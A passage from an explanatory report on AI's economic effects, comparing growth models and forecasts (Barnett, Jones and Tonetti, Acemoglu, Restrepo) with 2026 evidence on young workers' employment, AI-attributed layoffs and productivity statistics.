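| 4 | 26 | 241 |
| 10 | 31 | 303 |

With 100 times the remote labour, the gain depends most on whether σ is above or below 1, and hardly at all on the choice between 4 and 10.

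The model leaves out machines, buildings and land, so it treats 34% of tasks as 34% of the economy. That figure is reasonable. Jobs that people can do from home earn 46% of wages by Dingel and Neiman's count, and wages are about two thirds of GDP, so those jobs' wages are about 31% of GDP. The assumption about displaced workers is more doubtful, because about 27 million Americans would have to find in-person work and be as productive as the people already doing it.

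### Evidence for a high elasticity

Barnett's main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Millions of people also stopped working, which could explain much of that fall. Barnett argues that the damage should have been far worse if remote and in-person work were poor substitutes. Fitting the production function to American data since 2008 gives σ = 12.9, which Barnett says to take with "a huge grain of salt".

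The jobs that moved online were the ones best suited to remote work. An accountant's switch to working from home is weak evidence about whether more accounting could replace the work of a nurse or a roofer. Government support also propped up spending, and GDP statistics may have missed a decline in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

A more basic criticism is that measuring σ today cannot reveal a bottleneck that appears only when remote work is abundant. Imagine an economy that needs 100 hours of work, 34 remote and 66 in person. Thirty of the in-person hours go to meetings and lessons that would work equally well by video. The other 36 go to building and nursing, which nobody can do remotely. During a pandemic, the 30 hours move online with no loss of output, and an economist would conclude that remote and in-person work are almost perfect substitutes.

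Now suppose AI makes remote work unlimited. Everyone who works in person can switch to building and nursing, which raises those hours from 36 to 66. If the economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, output rises to:

66/36 ≈ 1.8

There is a limit to how much the whole economy's output can rise, however much remote work AI supplies. That limit appears only after remote work has more than tripled, and there are no data from an economy where that has happened.

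Barnett recognises that the pandemic might show that many tasks can be done remotely, rather than that σ is high. But Barnett argues that the gain would be large either way, because there would be more work to automate. That is fair, since output would rise about fivefold if 64% of work could be done remotely, σ were 0.5 and half of the displaced workers moved. However, this is far less than the 31-fold increase in the high case.

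Barnett also uses research on how easily skilled workers replace unskilled ones. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most were between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be closer to 4 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish low estimates. But skilled work is a poor stand-in for remote work, because surgeons and dentists are highly skilled and must work in person. The estimates also come from changes much smaller than a hundredfold increase.

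The low case uses a σ of 0.5 because economists often assume a value of about 0.5 between food and other goods, which can't replace food when people are hungry. Barnett treats this as a pessimistic lower bound. Jones and Tonetti use a lower value, 0.3, for substitution between tasks. They cite a review that puts the average σ between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper bounds for σ between tasks because the figures include the effect of switching whole tasks to machines.

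None of these numbers directly measures how well unlimited remote work could replace physical work. But the low case seems a better guide than the high one to what would happen if AI automated only remote work. Growth of tenfold or more would probably also require robots, or research that makes physical work much more productive.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to estimate how quickly AI could raise growth. In their model, a firm switches a task from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the person would have. They split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, into two parts:

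TFP growth = growth from people and other sources + capital's share of income × machines' extra rate of improvement

For American private business since 1950, this gives:

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and this accounts for essentially all of the growth.

To get these numbers, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when each task was automated. In a step they call "heroic", they had Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI, list tasks that have been essential since at least 1950 and estimate how far each was automated in different years. It estimated that machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

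They also estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth after 1950 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but firms had never used them for any task that people still did then. The tasks already done by machines would have become so cheap that hardly any spending went to them, so making them even cheaper would have added almost nothing to growth.

The 87% loss assumes that σ is 0.3. The loss is 57% if σ is 0.1, and 134% if σ is 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The figure depends even more on the dates of automation, which come from an AI tool, Deep Research, and its reading of history. If Deep Research overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum advantage of machines drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the case for a large loss mostly disappears. It is still very plausible that moving tasks to machines was essential to past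 growth.

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including tasks in research. They run two simulations:

| | AI continues past patterns | Every industry improves like computing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' extra rate of improvement | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
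| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040, unlimited around 2060 |

In the slower simulation, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would be if growth stayed constant. In the faster one, income becomes infinite unless people must always do some essential tasks. A real economy would run short of energy or materials first, so infinite income is best read as a sign that the model no longer applies. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which the simulations set at 0.5% a year.

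Coey's points about research aimed at bottlenecks and about digital workers are objections to these simulations. The model has a single stock of ideas that makes machines better at every task at once, and no separate process through which AI improves AI.

The objection about research seems strong, and the slower simulation is probably too slow. Digital workers would change the model's results less than it might appear, because machines in the model can already take over tasks and increase in number with investment. Digital workers would speed up growth if they could do tasks that ordinary machines would not be able to do for decades, but they would need robot bodies for physical tasks. Coey concedes that suggesting additions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

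Jones and Tonetti also estimate a one-off gain that is easier to compare with Barnett's. If machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 18%. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the gain to 50%, and moving half the displaced workers to other tasks would bring it close to Barnett's 90%. The low estimates therefore differ from Barnett's because of these two assumptions, not because of disagreement about what AI can do.

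### Forecasts for the next ten years

Acemoglu estimates how much AI will add over a decade by multiplying four numbers. The calculation, first released in 2024, is based on Hulten's theorem. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, repeat it with different inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
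| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of exposed work | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's result is:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

That is 0.07 percentage points a year, about a tenth of Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. The two estimates differ by a factor of three in the exposed share, about two in the share where using AI is profitable, and one and a half in the cost saving.

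The 19.9% comes from the 2023 halving test. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a looser standard, an index based on human abilities. A job can depend on abilities that AI has without AI saving much time on it, so combining the 60% with a 40% saving probably overstates the gain. Aghion and Bunel also assume that exposed tasks make up the same share of GDP as they do of all tasks.

The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that replacing people was worthwhile for only that share of the vision tasks where it was technically possible. Aghion and Bunel raise this to 50% because the cost of computing had been falling by about 22% a year. To estimate the saving in labour costs, Acemoglu averages the results of trials in writing and customer support. Aghion and Bunel add a trial in programming. With the lowest and highest inputs they consider reasonable, the gain ranges from 0.07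 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

They also estimate the gain by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 percentage points higher during the spread of electricity in the 1920s than before the First World War. In the United States, it rose by 0.8 points during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI is about as important as these technologies, it should add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual productivity growth until most firms have adopted it. This method avoids guessing about individual tasks, but it assumes how important AI is, which is the main question.

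Acemoglu's exposed share and his estimate of the saving are out of date because both are based on AI from 2023 or earlier. In Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's newer index, about 40% of labour time is within AI's reach. The 23% is also a poor guide now, because it describes vision systems and not general-purpose language models. Labour's share has little to do with what AI can do, so there is no similar reason to change it.

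With 40% exposure, a 40% saving in labour costs and Acemoglu's other two inputs, the economy gains 2.1% over ten years. If AI is profitable to use for half of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, the gain is 4.6%. If it is profitable for all of them and eliminates their labour costs, the gain is 23%, though Hulten's theorem is not reliable for such a large change. The gain therefore depends at least as much on whether firms find AI worth using as on what AI can do.

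Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses much larger savings. Claude estimated that the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that it made individual tasks about 80% faster. From this, Anthropic calculated that AI could add 1.8% a year to American labour productivity for ten years, even if models stopped improving. The Decoder reports that Anthropic later roughly halved the forecast after counting the tasks at which Claude failed. The forecast still depends on Claude's estimates of its own usefulness, and people mostly bring it tasks they expect it to do well.

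An OECD study, *Miracle or Myth*, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, allowing for likely adoption rates and links between sectors. According to Haskel and Corrado, published forecasts of the effect on labour productivity range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year, although most use this same kind of task-by-task calculation. The method is simple, but its results can vary widely because it multiplies several uncertain numbers.

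### When AI can do everything

Restrepo studies a more distant future in which AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing without limit. Long-run growth depends on certain kinds of work, called bottleneck work. If people alone did one of these kinds, its price would keep rising until computers could do it more cheaply, so machines end up doing some of every kind. Growth doesn't depend on the remaining work, called supplementary work, and people may remain the only ones who do some of it, such as live performance.

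At that point, labour and computing power are added together, with each person's work counted as the computing power needed to replace it. Output then grows as fast as computing power, or faster if AI also does research.

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose it takes $50 worth of computing to reproduce an hour of an architect's work. No client will pay an architect more than $50 an hour, but one might pay up to that much because hiring the architect frees computing power for other uses. Wages therefore don't fall to zero, but they stop rising with the economy. If total wages stayed at $15 trillion while GDP grew from $25 trillion to $250 trillion, labour's share of GDP would fall from 60% to 6%.

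Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. Individual workers can still earn less. Wages adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power holds back automation, but if the limit is AI's capabilities, a breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of people whose last remaining task it automates.

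In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure that workers would gain. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no such automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and going from partial to full automation could lower wages. The proof also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would have to compete with the rest of the economy for land and minerals, and might not be able to afford them. Restrepo acknowledges this limit but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

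Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will grow fast enough. Annual improvement in processor performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Another of their arguments is out of date. They cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, on which people averaged 62% and the best AI had scored 16%, but newer models have scored far above 16%. Their point about cost remains important, because an AI that can do a task may cost more than a person.

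### The estimates compared

The ten-year forecasts are low partly because they count only tasks that firms will find worth automating soon. The higher estimates mostly assume that automation is complete or that it speeds up as machines improve.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, low case | AI does all remote work, 34% of the total; σ = 0.5 | Output 1.9 times as high | Half of displaced workers move to in-person work |
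| Barnett, high case | The same, but σ = 10 | Output 31 to 303 times as high | σ stays far above 1 when remote work is abundant |
| Jones and Tonetti, one-off gain | Unlimited productivity in a third of GDP; σ = 0.3 | Output 18% higher | Nothing changes in the other two thirds |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | Machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 | AI automates work no faster than earlier technology did |
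| Jones and Tonetti, computing | Machines improve 9.5 points a year faster | Unlimited growth around 2060 | No essential task always needs a person |
| Acemoglu | AI affects 4.6% of GDP and saves 27% of labour costs there | TFP 0.7% higher after ten years | Using AI pays for only 23% of exposed tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI affects 30% of GDP and saves 40% of labour costs there | TFP 6.8% higher after ten years | 60% of GDP is exposed |
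| *Miracle or Myth* | Existing estimates of exposure and time savings, with likely adoption rates | TFP growth 0.25 to 0.6 points a year higher | How many firms adopt AI |
| Anthropic | Tasks become 80% faster; models stop improving | Labour productivity up 1.8% a year, or about half that after counting failures | Claude judges its own time savings correctly |
| Restrepo | AI can do all work; computing power grows without limit | Output grows with computing power; labour's share falls towards zero | No other input becomes scarce |

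## What employment, pay and productivity records show

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Total employment depends on so many things that one month's figures provide almost no evidence about AI's effects. Economists therefore compare groups of workers whom AI should affect differently.

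### Comparing more and less exposed jobs

The standard design compares employment in occupations with high and low exposure scores, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The less exposed occupations stand in for what would have happened without AI. Suppose employment of young workers grows 10% in less exposed occupations and shrinks 11% in more exposed ones. If both would have grown equally without AI, employment in the exposed occupations has fallen short by:

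1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

The two groups might well have grown at different rates anyway, because several other changes affected desk jobs at about the same time:

- Interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.
- Over-hiring. Technology companies took on many people during the pandemic and then cut back.
- Remote work. Beginners may learn more slowly when their colleagues are elsewhere, which makes experienced applicants more attractive.
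- Offshoring. If someone can do a job from home in Ohio, someone in another country can often do it for less.

Any of these could weaken hiring in exposed occupations even if nobody used AI.

### Young workers in American payroll records

The example uses real figures from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) for American workers aged 22 to 25 between November 2022 and June 2026. The study used ADP payroll records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, keeping the same firms throughout, and compared the two most exposed fifths of occupations on the 2023 index with the other three. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

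The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use Claude as an assistant.

To test rival explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while adjusting for other differences between them:

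| Adjustment | Employment growth, ages 22–25, most exposed relative to least | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 points lower | 11 to 25 lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower | 10 to 26 lower |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15 points lower | 6 to 24 lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points lower | 19 lower to 1 higher |
| All three | 8 points lower | 19 lower to 3 higher |

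Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap in these data. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes the gap, which counts against over-hiring in technology as the main cause. A gap also appears among jobs that people can't do remotely, so offshoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. But AI is also good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education could remove part of AI's own effect. No occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates, so it is hard to separate the effects of education and AI in the data.

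Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, was already falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, but the other 17 came after November 2022, and a simple return to normal can't explain them. However, with the fullest set of controls in an earlier version of the study, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier decline mostly to causes other than AI. That timing is plausible, since few firms used AI in 2023.

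Some economists, including Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management, instead blame a general hiring slump in which firms neither hire nor fire much (Fortune, 2026). This hurts people looking for a first job most, and employers often fill exposed jobs with people straight from university, aged 22 or older. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

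The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients resemble the rest of the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could easily be zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), summarizing the new version in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. They also say that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis. They present all of these findings as descriptive and do not claim to measure what AI caused.

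The monthly updates show no recovery so far. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline. That was smaller than the 4.3% decline ADP Research reported for June, but one slower month is not enough to indicate a recovery.

AI probably explains part of the gap since 2024, but the share could be small. The case would be stronger if national surveys showed a gap of similar size, or if the decline were clearly steeper in firms that had adopted AI.

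### How a large effect on new hires leaves totals almost unchanged

Total employment in the same payroll data rose by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This is compatible with a 19% gap for young workers because there are few of them. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample used for the monthly updates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). About 57% of that age group worked in the two most exposed fifths. If employment there had grown 10% instead of shrinking 11%, total employment would be higher by roughly:

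7.4% × 57% × 21% ≈ 0.9%

Over three and a half years, that is about a quarter of a per cent a year, which ordinary economic fluctuations easily hide. The true loss is smaller if some of the young people found less exposed jobs or firms hired older workers instead.

The same thing happens when firms stop replacing people who leave. An occupation with 1,000 workers might lose 100 each year and hire 100 others, half of them beginners. If firms then hire half as many beginners, employment falls by only 2.5% in the first year and nobody loses a job, but a beginner's chance of getting in halves. If this continues, the shortage will reach older age groups as the smaller groups of beginners age. The monthly data already show faint signs of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34.

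### Denmark, unemployment and firms that adopt AI

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's study of Denmark comes closer to measuring the effects of AI itself, because it links surveys of chatbot use to official records of jobs and pay. The first version, in 2025, covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and ruled out average effects larger than about 1% on earnings or hours. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that adoption has since changed which tasks Danish workers do and how they spend their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings.

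The 2026 version also finds the American pattern by age, with young workers in exposed jobs falling behind. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, this did not depend on whether their employer encouraged AI use. If AI were the cause, one would expect a steeper decline in firms that promoted it. The result is good evidence against the simple explanation that firms buy AI and stop hiring juniors. AI could still be a cause, since workers use chatbots without encouragement and firms may hold back on hiring because of what they expect AI to do later.

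American studies that compare firms disagree about what happens to junior employment when firms adopt AI. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger find that it falls sharply at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changes. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) also identifies adopters by their advertisements for staff to integrate AI, but finds that they grew 27% more than other firms, with senior staff growing 31% more and junior staff 6% more. Adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI, so AI may have had little to do with the 27%. Both studies find that adopters' staff shifted towards senior people, as one would expect if AI does beginners' tasks.

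Remote work, rather than AI, may still explain the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed occupations. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) find that it does, using online professional profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted the fall. The findings probably differ because the studies used different data, and neither source covers the whole labour market.

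Unemployment figures show no effect of AI. SIEPR reports that the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 using a measure of exposure based on use of Claude. These comparisons can miss the group most at risk, graduates who have never had a job, because statisticians sort unemployed people by their previous occupation. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

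Job losses are easier to see in a few occupations. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) describes 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI. Employment in them fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The group includes medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast, so employment in the other 17 occupations combined fell by more than 0.2%. Customer service representatives had some of the heaviest losses.

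### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The most quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs. Companies blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced in the United States from January to November 2026, 160% more than in the same months of 2025 (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). These were 21% of all announced cuts. But total announced cuts fell 41% from the same months of 2025, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026).

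The monthly figures vary widely. November's 20,992 AI-related cuts were more than 16 times October's. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes the firm's Andy Challenger as saying that insurers and makers of consumer products have joined technology companies in citing AI for job cuts. Some of these plans are long-term, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

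Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count relies on the reasons employers give, which nobody checks. It could be too high because "we are using AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak". Some companies also cut staff to free up money for AI investment, which is different from AI doing the work, and announced cuts may never happen.

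But the count could also be too low. It leaves out jobs that firms don't refill, freelancers whose contracts end, and unannounced layoffs at small companies. Some employers may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The payroll data suggest that AI's effect comes mainly through reduced hiring, which a count of layoffs would miss even if every company were honest about why it cut jobs.

American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people a month. Even if all the announced AI job cuts took place, they would make up less than 1% of all layoffs and discharges.

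### Productivity in the economy and its sectors

If AI lets people do more work in the same time, output per hour should rise. Official figures for American businesses outside farming show healthy growth but no clear break:

| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.0% a year |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

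Productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it, but growth was slower in 2025 than in 2024, although AI had improved and more firms were using it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the average since 2019 and the most recent figure, which is in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 2024 figure is on CME Group's *US* page of economic releases.

Measured productivity growth depends heavily on the starting date. Batten calculates in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that productivity grew 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. Part of that growth was recovery from a fall in 2022, and the upturn began when hardly any firms used language models.

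Growth figures for single quarters are even less reliable. The latest is an annual rate of 3.6%, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, but a later release lowered it to 1.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. That revision of one percentage point is larger than most forecasts of what AI adds to productivity growth in a year.

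Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, so most productivity growth came from other sectors. This fits the idea that AI helps office work more than factory work, but it is weak evidence that productivity has grown faster in sectors with a lot of digital work. It covers only one quarter, and the other sectors include shops, restaurants and building sites as well as banks and software companies.

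Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis (2026) find that American sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs up to 2024. SIEPR reports that job advertisements for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year. Together with the losses in customer service, this is roughly what one would expect if lower prices greatly increase demand for software but not for support calls.

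Official statistics may also miss gains in services. Statisticians usually estimate a service sector's output by dividing its revenue by a price index. Suppose AI lets law firms cut the price of a contract by 40%, and clients order a third more contracts. Revenue falls to about 80% of its old level (0.60 × 1.33). If the price index misses the cut, the statistics show output falling by 20% when it rose by 33%.

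### Growth from building data centres

Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside it speeds up anyone's work. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. The 92% figure doesn't measure AI's contribution to growth, because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres and $60 billion of that is spent on imported servers, investment rises by $100 billion but GDP rises by only $40 billion. Furman also noted that without the investment boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more.

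Extra equipment also raises output per hour directly. If capital receives 35% of income and the amount of capital per hour worked grows by 2%, output per hour rises by about 0.7% even if nobody uses their equipment better. Total factor productivity excludes this effect, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that its growth has not departed from recent levels. Information-processing equipment has risen to the share of American businesses' equipment it held in the early 2000s. Investment may therefore explain more of the recent growth in output per hour than faster knowledge work does, although some gains may be unmeasured because of the productivity J-curve.

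### Signs that a bottleneck is easing

Prices and quantities together would be more informative than employment or productivity alone. If digital work was holding a sector back and AI has made it cheap, the sector's prices should fall while it sells much more. Other combinations suggest different explanations:

| Price relative to other prices | Quantity sold | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises a lot | Digital work was a bottleneck and has become cheaper |
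| Falls | Hardly changes | AI has cut costs, but buyers don't want much more or another input is scarce |
| Falls | Falls | Buyers have found a substitute, such as doing the work themselves with AI |
| Rises | Rises | Demand has grown |

Consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October 2026, so a service whose price rose by 1% became cheaper relative to other prices. AI and creative production on Upwork, where contracts multiplied while earnings per contract fell, could belong in the first row. Freelance writing seems closer to the third.

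Pay for the remaining tasks is the other sign to look for. If AI drafts contracts almost free and clients want many more of them, lawyers who can check and negotiate those contracts should become scarce, and their pay should rise. Average pay in the occupation is a poor guide to this because it can rise without anyone getting a raise. If a firm pays one junior $60,000 and one senior $120,000, the average is $90,000. If the junior leaves and isn't replaced, the average rises to $120,000.

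Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid this problem by separating new hires from people who stayed at the same firm. Starting pay rose modestly faster for older people hired into exposed jobs, as it would if experience had become scarcer. But among people who stayed, base pay rose more slowly in exposed jobs. Both differences are small, and the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which make up much of the pay in some of the most exposed occupations.
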